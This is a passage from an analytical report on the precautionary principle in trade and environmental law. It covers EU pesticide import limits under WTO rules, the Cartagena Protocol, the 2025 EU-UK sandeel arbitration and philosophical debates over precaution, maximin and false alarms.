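The EU's exports further weaken its position. The EU still allows European companies to make many pesticides that it has banned and sell them abroad, and these exports are growing, according to Euronews' *EU exports of banned pesticides surge despite Brussels' pledge to stop* (2026). A government could more easily persuade others that a chemical threatens ecosystems worldwide if it first stopped exports of the chemical to them.

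The Commission has tried to keep some discretion by saying it would cut a limit only "if considered appropriate in the light of the outcome of an impact assessment", and it began work on a general assessment in November 2025. De Belder thinks this lets it decide on grounds other than risk, while foodwatch (2025), a consumer group that wants the tolerances revoked, fears that economic interests will keep them in place. But the Commission's own guidelines on precaution require it to weigh the consequences first, and the fipronil judgment shows what can happen if it does not. Whitworth (2026) reports in *Countries try to solve food safety trade disputes at WTO meeting* that at the November meeting several countries, including the United States, were still worried about the end of import tolerances.

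### Could Article 5.7 cover these rules?

The EU's 2023 limits are almost certainly not a health measure under the SPS Agreement insofar as they protect bees abroad. Annex A of the agreement defines a health measure as one that protects people, animals or plants "within the territory of the Member" that adopts it. A footnote counts wild fauna as animals, so the definition covers bees in Spain but not in Brazil. Annex A also refers to risks from contaminants in food, whereas bees are at risk from spraying or sowing, long before the crop becomes food. The EU seems to have recognised this, since it notified the limits under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade instead, which covers product rules that are not health measures in this sense.

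An exporter might answer that a limit on residues in food is an SPS measure whatever the reason for it. The EU would then be worse off. Article 5.7 would not apply, because EFSA had enough evidence to assess the risk to consumers. EFSA found the Codex limits safe, so the EU's stricter limits would have no basis under Article 5.1 either. The EU could not rely on uncertainty about pollinators instead, because that is a different risk.

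If the SPS Agreement does not apply, the EU must defend the limits under general trade law, which allows exceptions for measures that protect animal life or conserve natural resources but has no equivalent of Article 5.7's rule on provisional measures. The closest precedent is a 1998 dispute about an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require their fleets to protect sea turtles. The Appellate Body avoided deciding whether a government may protect animals outside its territory. It said only that these turtles migrate through American waters, which gave the United States a sufficient connection with them.

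The Commission's claim that persistent chemicals have a connection with EU territory looks like an attempt to fit this precedent. The claim is plausible for pollutants that travel around the world in air and water. It is much weaker for pollinators, because wild bees in Brazil do not reach Europe. The EU would have to rely on a less direct link, such as a shared interest in biodiversity, and no WTO ruling has yet accepted a link that loose.

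The United States first lost the shrimp case because it had applied its ban too rigidly and had not negotiated seriously with all the countries affected. It then agreed to accept foreign programmes that protected turtles about as well as its own, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. The EU could improve its chances in the same way, by keeping tolerances for growers who can show they use an insecticide without exposing bees.

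Article 5.7 is more useful for pesticides that may harm consumers, because protecting Europeans from residues in their food is an SPS aim. Whether the EU could rely on it would still depend on the substance. The Commission says that no exposure to the hazardous group should be allowed, but admits that for some of these pesticides "it is nevertheless possible to establish safe maximum residue levels". For those pesticides the evidence is sufficient, so Article 5.7 does not apply. If assessors have good reason to suspect that a pesticide disrupts hormones but cannot tell whether any dose is safe, the EU could restrict it provisionally. It would then have to seek the missing evidence and review the limit, and the bill's wording on imports imposes neither duty.

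### Adopting the same rules

Two governments can also end a dispute by applying the same law. According to *EU states to review UK food exports deal outline* (Mishra, 2026), EU member states were due to examine the outline of a deal with the United Kingdom on food exports in November 2026. The European Commission's draft text, *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom*, would create a common area for food, animal and plant health, covering pesticides, contaminants, residues and most other food rules. In these fields the UK would apply the same rules as the EU, apart from agreed exceptions, and update them whenever the EU does, which the draft calls "dynamic alignment". Most animals, plants and food could then move between the UK and the EU with no more certificates and checks than goods moving within the EU.

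Unless the final agreement makes an exception, British confectioners would have to stop using the whitener E171, which is banned in the EU but lawful in Great Britain. The scientists would still disagree, but their disagreement would no longer affect trade. Similarly, Britain would adopt the EU's residue limits for clothianidin and thiamethoxam, and an exporter in Brazil or the United States would face technical zero in both markets.

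The UK would give up the right to choose its own level of protection in these fields, which the WTO leaves to every member, and would follow rules on which it has no vote. The draft also preserves the exclusive power of the EU's Court of Justice to interpret EU law, so British ministers could not interpret the shared rules for themselves. These terms may be reasonable for a country whose largest customer for food is next door, but the United States seems very unlikely to accept them to sell more soybeans.

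Common rules are also not necessarily cautious. If the EU gives most pesticides longer approvals, as the Omnibus bill proposes, Britain would have to do the same unless its final agreement with the EU exempts pesticide approvals. The draft agreement may still change before the two sides sign it, and it will bind them only after both have ratified it.

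## Precaution in environmental treaties and the 2025 sandeel ruling

The SPS Agreement never uses the word "precaution", so the EU had to draw the principle from outside the agreement when it defended its bans on hormones and genetically modified crops. Many environmental treaties, by contrast, include the principle. Judges applying such a treaty need not decide whether precaution is part of general international law, but they must decide what the treaty's version requires and how it fits with the treaty's other duties.

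### Modified organisms under the Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol, which the EU cited without success in *EC-Biotech*, has more than 170 parties. It covers living modified organisms, such as seeds, fish and microbes whose genes scientists have altered. The first shipment of an organism intended for release into the environment requires notice to the importing country and that country's consent. The country has 270 days to approve the import, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline, and silence does not count as consent. A simpler procedure applies to crops that people will eat, feed to animals or process.

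Under Article 10.6, a lack of scientific certainty about how far an organism could harm an importing country's biodiversity "shall not prevent" the country from taking a decision to avoid or minimise that harm. The country also takes risks to human health into account. For example, it could refuse modified salmon eggs because nobody knows whether escaped fish would breed with wild ones. Article 10.6 does not oblige the country to refuse, and unlike Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, it does not require a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

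The protocol's trigger resembles the one in Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement but is easier to meet. The protocol requires a risk assessment before a decision under Article 10, and the country may then act on the uncertainty that remains. Suppose assessors conclude that a modified grass could do anything from negligible to moderate harm to native meadows. If that assessment is adequate, Article 5.7 no longer applies, and a WTO member would have to defend a refusal under Article 5.1. Under the protocol, the country could still rely on the uncertainty to justify refusing the grass.

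| | Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement | Cartagena Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| When a government may act | The evidence does not permit an adequate risk assessment | Too little information to be certain how great the harm could be |
| Who produces the evidence | The government must seek it | The government may make the exporter carry out or pay for the assessment |
| When it must reconsider | Within a reasonable period | When an exporter points to new information or changed circumstances; it must reply within 90 days |

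The review duty is the more important difference. A refusal under the protocol can stand indefinitely if nobody produces new information, and exporters may not pay for studies of a crop with few buyers.

The protocol's preamble says that it does not change countries' rights and obligations under existing agreements, but that this does not subordinate it to them. This leaves open which treaty prevails in a conflict. A cautious government can usually avoid a conflict, because the protocol permits refusals without requiring them and does not prevent further research. Since the *EC-Biotech* panel declined to apply the protocol, a WTO member that refuses a modified seed would be wise to meet the conditions of Article 5.7 as well.

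### Has precaution become general international law?

In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body left open whether precaution had become customary law and so bound even states that had joined no treaty containing it. International courts have since given the principle more weight, but in the leading rulings they have not declared it a customary rule in its own right.

In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea told Australia, Japan and New Zealand to act with "prudence and caution" during their dispute over southern bluefin tuna catches, but it did not name the precautionary principle. In 2010 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill on their shared river. It accepted that a precautionary approach might help to interpret their treaty on the river, but rejected Argentina's argument that precaution reversed the burden of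 proof.

The Law of the Sea Tribunal's seabed chamber went further in an advisory opinion of February 2011. A company needs a state sponsor to mine the deep seabed beyond national waters, and the International Seabed Authority had asked what sponsoring states must do. The chamber said precaution was binding on them because the Authority's mining regulations included it. It also considered precaution part of due diligence, a state's general duty to take proper care that those it sponsors do not cause damage. A state would breach that duty if it ignored "plausible indications of potential risks" because the evidence was insufficient.

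The chamber added that the many treaties containing precaution had "initiated a trend" towards making it customary law. Governments often cite this sentence, but the chamber did not say that precaution was already customary law.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, requested by the UN General Assembly, the ICJ confirmed that states have a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the environment. It treated precaution as a guide to interpreting the relevant rules and as part of the due diligence this duty requires. The court used the phrase "precautionary approach or principle", which avoided choosing between the two terms, over which the United States and the EU had disagreed in the hormones case.

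These opinions make it harder for a state to excuse inaction by pointing to unfinished science. They are less useful to a government defending an import ban, because they concern duties to protect the environment and barely address when a government may restrict trade in food. Even if precaution became customary law, the EU would still face the Appellate Body's ruling that the principle does not override Articles 5.1 and 5.2. A government usually has a stronger case if the treaty in dispute mentions precaution, as the EU-UK fishing rules do.

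### Why the UK stopped sandeel fishing

Sandeels are small, eel-like fish that spend much of their lives buried in sand. Puffins, kittiwakes, seals, whales and larger fish eat them. Boats, most of them Danish, catch sandeels between April and July for factories that turn them into fishmeal and oil. The EU held about 97 per cent of the North Sea sandeel quota in 2024, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025).

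The EU and the UK set catch limits using advice from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental science body. ICES aims to leave enough adult sandeels to replenish the stock, but it does not calculate whether enough remain for a particular bird colony. Adult sandeels rarely move between sandbanks, so boats can deplete one bank while the stock as a whole stays healthy. The bank may take several years to recover. Seabirds feeding chicks cannot easily go elsewhere, because they have to keep returning to the nest.

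On 26 March 2024, the UK banned all vessels from fishing for sandeel in the English waters of the North Sea, and the Scottish Government did the same in all Scottish waters. The two governments made separate decisions on different evidence. The EU challenged both under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which has governed its trade and fishing relations with the UK since Brexit. It was the first case heard under the agreement. Three arbitrators heard it in The Hague in January 2025 and issued a unanimous ruling in April, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025).

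### What the agreement requires

Article 494 of the agreement defines the precautionary approach to fisheries. A government may not use a lack of "adequate scientific information" as a reason to delay or forgo measures that conserve fish, the species that depend on them, or their environment. This definition is broader than Principle 15 because it does not mention serious damage or cost-effective measures. Unlike Article 5.7, it contains no duty to do research or to review a closure.

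Precaution is one of nine principles to which each side must "have regard" when it regulates fishing in its own waters. Another is that measures should be proportionate and non-discriminatory, while preserving each side's freedom to regulate. The duty concerning science is stricter, because Article 496 requires a government to base its measures on the "best available scientific advice", which comes principally but not exclusively from ICES.

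The agreement also gave each side's boats "full access" to the other's waters, within their quotas, until 30 June 2026. This adjustment period was meant to give the fishing industry some stability after Brexit.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal held that scientific advice must be objective, transparent, methodologically rigorous and grounded in evidence. Advice is the "best available" if it compares well with other advice that the government had or could reasonably have obtained. The measure must also have a "rational or objective relationship" with the advice, a test very close to the one the Appellate Body developed for Article 5.1. A challenger need not produce a better study, but if it relies only on flaws in the government's advice, those flaws must be serious and very clear.

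### A computer model of the North Sea

The advice on English waters combined a review of published research with a computer model called Ecopath with Ecosim. The model estimates the amount of each group of species in a food web, what the group eats and what eats it. It then calculates how the extra food would affect the other groups if boats caught fewer sandeels. Two scientists developed the North Sea version over six years and published it in 2007. An ICES working group approved an updated version in 2015, and three British scientific bodies later added data up to 2020.

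To simulate closing only UK waters, the scientists had to estimate what share of the North Sea catch came from those waters. They calculated an average of 58 per cent for 2003 to 2020, with a range from 38 to 73 per cent. Using the average, they predicted that the total weight of seabirds in the North Sea would be 7 per cent higher after about ten years.

The EU argued that the model was too flawed to count as scientific advice. The tribunal considered five criticisms:

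| The EU's criticism | The tribunal's answer |
|---|---|
| The 58 per cent figure ignored Norwegian catches, and the true share was 39 per cent | The omission probably exaggerated the benefits, but the EU did not show that it undermined the model |
| The model treated all sandeels alike, although kittiwakes eat young ones and boats catch older ones | The UK could not reasonably have obtained data in a form that would let it separate them |
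| The advice combined diving birds with surface feeders | Separate results would have been useful, but the total would not have changed |
| The model spread predators evenly across the sea | The EU did not show that the data for a more realistic map were available |
| The model assumed constant fishing until 2100 | The EU did not prove that this was a mistake |

The criticism about Norway had the clearest effect on the numbers. If the UK's share of the catch was near the bottom of the estimated range, the predicted gain in seabirds fell from 7 to 4 per cent. The tribunal could not see how the EU had calculated its figure of 39 per cent, or why the British scientists had not used ICES data that included Norway's catch.

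The EU thought the model's assumption that predators are evenly spread was probably its most important flaw. Birds with chicks feed near their nests, and the EU said few fishing grounds were within their range. A model that ignores where the birds are cannot show whether closing a distant sandbank would help them. The British scientists had acknowledged this limitation and said it could make some of their estimates too high or too low. The tribunal found that the EU had not shown that better advice was reasonably obtainable, which is a forgiving test where the science is poor. It did not find that the model was right about the birds.

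Scotland relied on a long review of research rather than a model of its own, and the EU accepted the review as the best available advice. But the EU argued that the research supported closing only the areas where kittiwakes feed their chicks. The tribunal disagreed because the review also described possible benefits for other seabirds, seals, porpoises and the sandeels themselves. It therefore found that both closures had an adequate scientific basis.

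ICES had given both the EU and the UK some support in a 2023 reply to their joint request. It said that protecting the local food supply of nesting birds was a matter for national rules, but it also suggested evaluating how closures could be targeted "to maximize the benefits while minimizing the costs".

### Can precaution rescue poor advice?

Both governments' officials had cited precaution when they recommended the closures, because they knew the benefits were uncertain. Before the tribunal, the UK went further and argued that precaution would justify the closures even if the scientific information was inadequate. The EU replied that a government cannot rely on precaution if it failed to get advice it could reasonably have obtained.

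The tribunal did not have to choose between these positions, because it had found the advice good enough. But the UK conceded at the hearing that a government cannot in good faith rely on a gap in the evidence if it created the gap by deciding not to seek readily available information. Article 5.7 goes further, since it requires a government to keep looking for evidence after it acts.

### Why only the English closure failed

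The UK lost on the duty to have regard to proportionality, even though this was less strict than the duty concerning science. The Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal held that a government must seriously consider proportionality and give reasons, but may still adopt a measure that departs from it. The benefits need not exceed the costs, partly because seabirds and fishing revenue have no common unit. But the further the costs exceed the benefits, the more doubtful the measure becomes. The tribunal said it would check whether the government had weighed everything important, but would not redo the weighing itself.

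British officials had told the minister that the English closure would hurt the Danish fleet and fishmeal factories. They estimated that foreign boats earned £41.2 million a year in revenue (not profit) from the sandeels they would no longer be able to catch. They expected the boats to recover some of this by catching other fish, or sandeels in EU waters. The tribunal thought the officials might have underestimated the economic costs, but it did not rule against the UK for that reason.

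The tribunal ruled against the UK because the decision documents did not properly consider the EU's right of access during the adjustment period. The main briefing said only that the closure would not breach any access obligations. It did not discuss the value of the stability the two sides had promised each other, or why the closure could not wait until July 2026. The tribunal regarded a treaty right as more than the money fishing companies earn from it, so an estimate of lost revenue was not enough. It concluded that the omission had "compromised the weighing and balancing exercise". The English closure therefore also breached the EU's right of access.

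The Scottish documents mentioned the right of access and explained that action was urgent because bird flu had killed large numbers of seabirds in 2022. They estimated the cost to EU boats at £3.1 million to £4 million a year. Officials had considered closing only part of Scottish waters, but expected boats to move to the open areas. The tribunal accepted that the Scottish Government had weighed the relevant factors.

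The EU also claimed that the closures discriminated against its boats, which caught nearly all the sandeels. The tribunal rejected this claim because the ban applied to British boats too, and the UK had chosen to protect sandeels for their role in the food web. The unequal effect came from the quota shares in the agreement.

The distinction between the two closures matters in practice, even though a few more pages of analysis might have saved the English one. The missing analysis concerned whether waiting two years would harm the birds. If the harm would have been small, the UK could have honoured its promise and closed the fishery afterwards. Otherwise, officials should have been able to explain why waiting was dangerous, as their Scottish colleagues did.

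### Weak evidence and poor weighing are separate faults

The English closure failed even though it was supported by a numerical forecast, which the Scottish closure survived without. A better model would not have saved the English decision, because even if the UK had known for certain that seabirds would increase by 7 per cent, it would still have had to decide whether that gain justified cutting short the EU's access. Equally, however carefully a government weighs the benefits against the lost access, it cannot justify a closure without a sound reason to think it will help the birds.

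The two faults can affect each other, because a government that exaggerates the benefits of a measure will give them too much weight in the balancing. The tribunal accepted that a serious error of this kind could matter, but it did not think the probable overestimate of the seabird gain was enough by itself to show that the UK had disregarded proportionality.

The faults also need different remedies. A government with weak evidence has to do more research, and may have to lift its measure if the results don't support it. A government that failed to weigh a relevant factor can reconsider and may reach the same decision, as the Commission could have done after the fipronil judgment.

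The UK took the second course. On the day the ruling became public, the UK Government's *Response to arbitration tribunal final report* called the fault a "procedural error", said that the UK did not have to reopen English waters, and promised to correct the error in good faith. Wolters Kluwer's *Sandeels and Sovereignty* reports that on 25 June 2025, less than two months after the ruling, the UK announced a new decision, made using updated advice and evidence, to keep the ban.

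The tribunal found that the UK had not properly considered whether the English ban was proportionate. It did not decide whether the expected benefits justified a full closure, so that article overstates the ruling when it says the tribunal found the ban disproportionate. The ruling left the UK free to keep the ban if it could show that it had now weighed the EU's rights.

The adjustment period for fishing access was due to end in June 2026, but at a summit in May 2025 the UK and the EU agreed to allow each other's boats into their waters for a further 12 years. A government that closes a shared fishery during that time will probably have to explain again why conservation cannot wait.

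## Is precaution a sound rule of decision?

WTO panels and EU courts decide whether a government may act before the science is settled, but mostly leave the government to judge whether acting early is wise. Philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about whether it is. Some of their arguments are about logic, and others depend on how often early restrictions turn out to be mistakes.

### The case for acting early

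The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies, dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. Britain banned the last common form of the mineral in 1999. Defenders of precaution think such delays are predictable, for three reasons:

1. Some harms cannot be undone. No treatment removes asbestos fibres from the lungs, and mesothelioma, a cancer they cause, is nearly always fatal.
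2. Evidence often arrives after exposure. Mesothelioma usually takes decades to appear, so workers may breathe the dust for a generation before doctors see enough cases to prove the link.
3. People who profit from a product have little reason to look for harm. If the law treats the product as safe until someone proves otherwise, a company that pays for a safety study has more to lose than to gain.

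If these premises hold, regulators who wait for proof will keep acting too late. Politics makes this worse, because identifiable firms usually bear the costs of prevention soon, while the harm from doing nothing comes later and is spread more widely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher Daniel Steel argues from this record that when people have systematically made serious errors of one type, they should look for a corrective, and that precaution is one.

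This is a good argument for acting before the proof is complete and for making companies test what they sell. It does not establish how much evidence a regulator needs or how drastic the response should be. The third premise is also weaker for pesticides and food additives, which companies must test before selling them in the EU. The case studies began with known disasters, where the warnings had proved right, so they cannot show how many other warnings proved wrong.

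### Dangers on every side

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the strong version of the principle, which he defines as a duty to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some possible risk. For example, long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs but keep good drugs from people who need them. Closing nuclear plants removes the danger of an accident but may mean burning more coal.

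One of his examples is a proposal to cut the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The change would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close some water companies, and that their customers would then dig wells containing even more arsenic. Some researchers estimate that each $7.25 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, because people with less money tend to be less healthy. On that disputed figure, the new limit could cause almost 30 deaths a year. A rule against all possible risks would therefore reject both the old limit and the new one.

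Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem for psychological reasons. They notice what they might lose from a new technology more than what they would gain, and they tend to assume that nature is benign. The principle then seems to give clear guidance because they consider only one of the dangers.

Defenders reply that hardly anyone holds the version Sunstein attacks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most formulations apply only to serious threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Sunstein accepts the mild versions and calls the Commission's 2000 communication "generally quite sensible". He objects mainly to its preference for health over economic considerations, since a very slight health gain would not justify enormous spending.

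So his argument does not defeat the principle as EU law applies it. But requiring a serious threat is only a partial answer, because there can be serious threats on both sides of a decision, as with nuclear accidents and coal smoke. A regulator still has to compare the danger of a product with the danger of restricting it. Sunstein says, correctly, that adding this comparison makes the principle much less distinctive. The mild version is still useful, though, against the view that costly measures should wait for certainty. In a 1998 survey he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem.

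### Peterson's proofs

*The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson, 2006) argues that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that might have fatal outcomes. It sets out conditions that any sensible rule of choice should meet, then proves that precaution conflicts with them. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) reconstructs the proofs from weaker assumptions, which makes the source of the conflict easier to see.

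The first proof concerns a rule that prefers the option less likely to end in catastrophe and treats options as equally good if they are equally likely to do so. Suppose a town must choose between two flood walls, each with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and drowning the town. The first wall also leaves a 10 per cent chance of flooded cellars, and the second a 40 per cent chance. Under the rule, the walls are equally good. This contradicts one of Peterson's conditions, under which the first wall is better because, other things being equal, an option is better if it makes a bad outcome less likely.

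A defender can avoid this objection by dropping the second part of the rule and letting ordinary considerations break ties. Peterson's second proof therefore uses a more modest rule, which rules out an option only if it is sufficiently more likely than another to end in an equally bad catastrophe. He sets this rule against the idea that likelihood and desirability both matter, so that worse results in every other case can outweigh a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

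Suppose a third wall would cut the chance of collapse from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, but building it would close the harbour where most of the townspeople work. If that reduction is large enough to trigger the rule, the town must build the wall, and anyone who thinks it could reasonably keep its harbour instead has to reject the rule.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objects that Peterson assumes people can weigh catastrophes against ordinary losses, which believers in precaution deny. Peterson's reply, *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), suggests that the proof could cover outcomes that people cannot compare. Stewart shows that it can. The contradiction requires only a single case in which the more dangerous option is acceptable, so not every pair of outcomes has to be comparable.

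In this form, the proof is hard to dispute but less damaging. A government cannot always refuse a greater chance of catastrophe and also sometimes accept one, but it can consistently refuse if it is willing to close the harbour. Most of the laws on precaution avoid the problem because they permit caution without requiring it, or require measures to be proportionate. Stewart also explores a way to combine cost-benefit analysis with caution. A decision-maker would first weigh costs and benefits under each reasonable set of probabilities and keep only the options that are best under at least one set. The decision-maker would then use caution to choose among those options.

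### Protectionism and priorities

In *What Price Safety?* (2002), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone makes the more practical objections that precaution invites protectionism and distorts a government's priorities. His main example, which Sunstein repeats, is the EU's limit on aflatoxins, poisons that can cause liver cancer and come from mould on nuts and grain. Majone reports that the EU's stricter standard would prevent about one death a year in a population where 33,000 people die of liver cancer annually. World Bank economists expected it to cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the EU by 64 per cent.

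The forecast seems to have been too pessimistic, at least for peanuts. In *Does European Aflatoxin Regulation Hurt Groundnut Exporters from Africa?*, Xiong and Beghin (2012) examined trade after the EU tightened its limit in 2002 and found no significant effect on African exports. But even a modest cost may be too much to prevent one death a year if the same effort could save more lives elsewhere.

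The example is also odd for an argument about precaution, because scientists already knew that aflatoxins cause cancer. The EU was choosing a very high level of protection against a known risk, which WTO members may do without citing uncertainty. Majone's complaint therefore applies to strict regulation in general.

Trade law already has ways to limit protectionism, including the ban on arbitrary differences in levels of protection and the duties of research and review in Article 5.7. These work imperfectly, but a government that wants to shelter its farmers can also abuse ordinary risk assessment.

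The objection about priorities is harder to answer. Regulators have limited staff, and if they assume the worst about the risks they understand least, they will neglect well-known risks that kill people. But if they always start with the best-documented risks, they will act late on new ones, as they did with asbestos. A sensible compromise is to fund research into poorly understood risks before spending much more on controlling them, unless the harm could be both severe and permanent.

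### When the worst case should decide

Some philosophers try to make precaution precise with a rule called maximin, which recommends the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The usual alternative is to choose the option with the highest expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

Suppose a company wants to sell a new seed coating, and farmers will keep using their present one if the government refuses. The figures below are invented. They show the change from the present situation in millions of euros, including harm to health and the environment.

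| Decision | Coating is harmless | Coating is harmful | Worst outcome | Expected value, 5% chance of harm | Expected value, 20% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | +100 | −900 | −900 | +50 | −100 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin means refusing the coating however unlikely the harm is. Maximising expected value means allowing it if the chance of harm is below 10 per cent and refusing it if the chance is higher, so the two rules give different results at 5 per cent and the same result at 20. If experts can say only that the chance lies between 1 and 30 per cent, the expected value of allowing the coating could be anywhere from +90 to −200, so the expected-value rule does not determine whether to allow it.

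Maximin can also lead to absurd decisions. If the possible loss were 5 instead of 900, the government would still have to refuse the coating under maximin, giving up a possible gain of 100 to avoid a trivial loss. A related rule, minimax regret, avoids this by comparing how much worse each decision could turn out than the alternative. With a possible loss of 5, the government could regret allowing the coating by at most 5 but refusing it by as much as 100, so it should allow the coating. With a possible loss of 900, minimax regret leads to refusal, as maximin does.

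Maximin does not always favour restriction either. Suppose a pest might arrive that only the new coating can control, and that farmers would lose 1,200 to it without the coating. Refusing the coating now has the worse worst outcome, so maximin recommends allowing it. The rule can therefore choose between options when there are dangers on both sides, which answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis. But its recommendation depends heavily on which possibilities someone lists.

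*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes. One is that nobody can give precise probabilities, so it is better to decide as if the odds were unfavourable. The other is that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when the probabilities are known. Many people reason in the second way. Sunstein notes that most would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the average loss from the gamble is $19.80.

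Only the first reason resembles the case for a provisional measure under Article 5.7, because known probabilities would normally allow an adequate risk assessment. A government that simply dislikes large losses can set its appropriate level of protection accordingly and act under the ordinary rule.

### Gardiner's four conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) accepts that maximin is a poor general rule and limits it to cases that meet four conditions. He takes the first three from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, and adds the fourth himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the conditions as follows:

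- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

These conditions remove the absurd cases. Maximin would not apply to a possible loss of 5, because that loss is not unacceptable, and the last condition excludes disasters that someone has merely imagined. Gardiner thinks his version explains why people buy insurance and why climate change calls for precaution.

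The food whitener E171 fits some of the conditions well. Nobody could estimate how likely it was to harm people, and most consumers would lose little if their chewing gum were less white. It is harder to say whether the possible harm was unacceptable, because that depends on how many people might fall ill. Hormone-treated beef fits less well, because the American and Canadian governments and many scientists thought they had enough evidence to estimate the risk.

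The second condition depends on whose gains count. European officials may care little about the extra food that a modified crop would provide, while poor farmers and consumers elsewhere care a great deal. A government that considers only its own voters could therefore apply maximin too often. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes a different objection, that several practices from navigation together match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single principle does.

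Gardiner's answer also gives no rule for many ordinary regulatory decisions, because regulators often know something about the probabilities and the possible harm is often serious but not catastrophic. He gives a defensible reason for extreme caution in a small number of cases, but most provisional bans need another justification.

### The value of finding out

A temporary restriction can make sense even to someone who only wants to maximise expected value, because it keeps a choice open while more information arrives. Economists call this advantage "quasi-option value", an idea Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced in 1974.

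Suppose the harm from the seed coating, which has a 5 per cent chance of occurring, would be permanent. Allowing the coating now has an expected value of 50. Suppose also that a two-year study would show for certain whether the coating is harmful, but the delay would reduce the benefits of a harmless coating from 100 to 90. If the government waits and allows the coating only if it is harmless, the expected value is 95 per cent of 90, or 85.5. Waiting is therefore better than either allowing the coating now or refusing it for good.

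The result depends on the harm being hard to undo and on delay costing little. If officials could detect harm quickly and withdraw the coating at a cost of 50, allowing it at once would have an expected value of 92.5, so they should not wait. In the original example, the government should not wait if the delay would cost more than about 47.

This justifies Article 5.7 better than maximin does, because it explains why a provisional measure comes with duties of research and review. A government that restricts a product without researching it gives up the product's benefits and learns nothing, and if it never reviews the measure, it doesn't use what it learns. But studies are seldom decisive, and a restriction kept in place through a series of ambiguous ones may do more harm than good.

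### Steel's consistency test

Steel offers a more flexible principle than Gardiner's. It starts from the rule that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction when a threat is serious. A government must then specify the harm it wants to prevent, how much evidence it requires, and what measure it will take, and keep these in proportion. Steel divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the principle must not also recommend against the measure it supports. Efficiency means that the government should choose the least costly of the measures that pass this test.

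For example, suppose a government wants no insecticide on the market that might seriously harm farm workers. If it bans every product that scientists can describe a possible way for workers to be seriously harmed by, it will have to ban the suspect insecticide and all the substitutes. If spraying nothing would also endanger workers, by letting disease-carrying insects multiply, the rule excludes every option. If the government instead requires a sound animal study before it acts, and only the suspect product has had worrying results in one, the rule gives a usable answer. Steel recommends the least demanding standard of evidence that yields such an answer. If a lower dose would protect workers as well as a ban, efficiency favours the lower dose.

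The consistency test directly answers Sunstein by turning his complaint into a way of checking a rule before using it. But a ban that ruins thousands of farmers still passes the test if it does not cause the kind of harm the government set out to prevent. Efficiency does not solve this problem, because it compares the costs of different measures and does not weigh those costs against the benefits of protection. Article 5.6 of the SPS Agreement has the same limitation, but the Commission's guideline on benefits and costs does not.

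### How often is the alarm false?

Critics often say that precaution leads governments to regulate harmless things. Hansen and Tickner tested this in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* by collecting the critics' own examples. They searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and found 88 alleged false alarms. A few authors supplied most of them.

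To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two requirements. A regulator must have acted on a suspected risk, and later science must have shown with "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. The researchers relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national agencies, and otherwise on the scientific literature. They sorted the cases as follows:

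| Result | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody had regulated | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the four false alarms involved restrictions on products. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that gave rats bladder cancer through a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. American regulators also took years to approve irradiation, which kills bacteria in food. In a third case, the government had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 as a precaution against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected.

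The fourth was more serious. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base in which one soldier died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and the government suspended the programme. Hansen and Tickner still think the original decision may have been reasonable, because scientists had good grounds to fear a pandemic.

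The review found few proven false alarms in the critics' lists. Steel reached a similar view when he examined cases of supposedly excessive precaution. In many, governments had not regulated at all, and in most of the others the restrictions were mild and easy to reverse.

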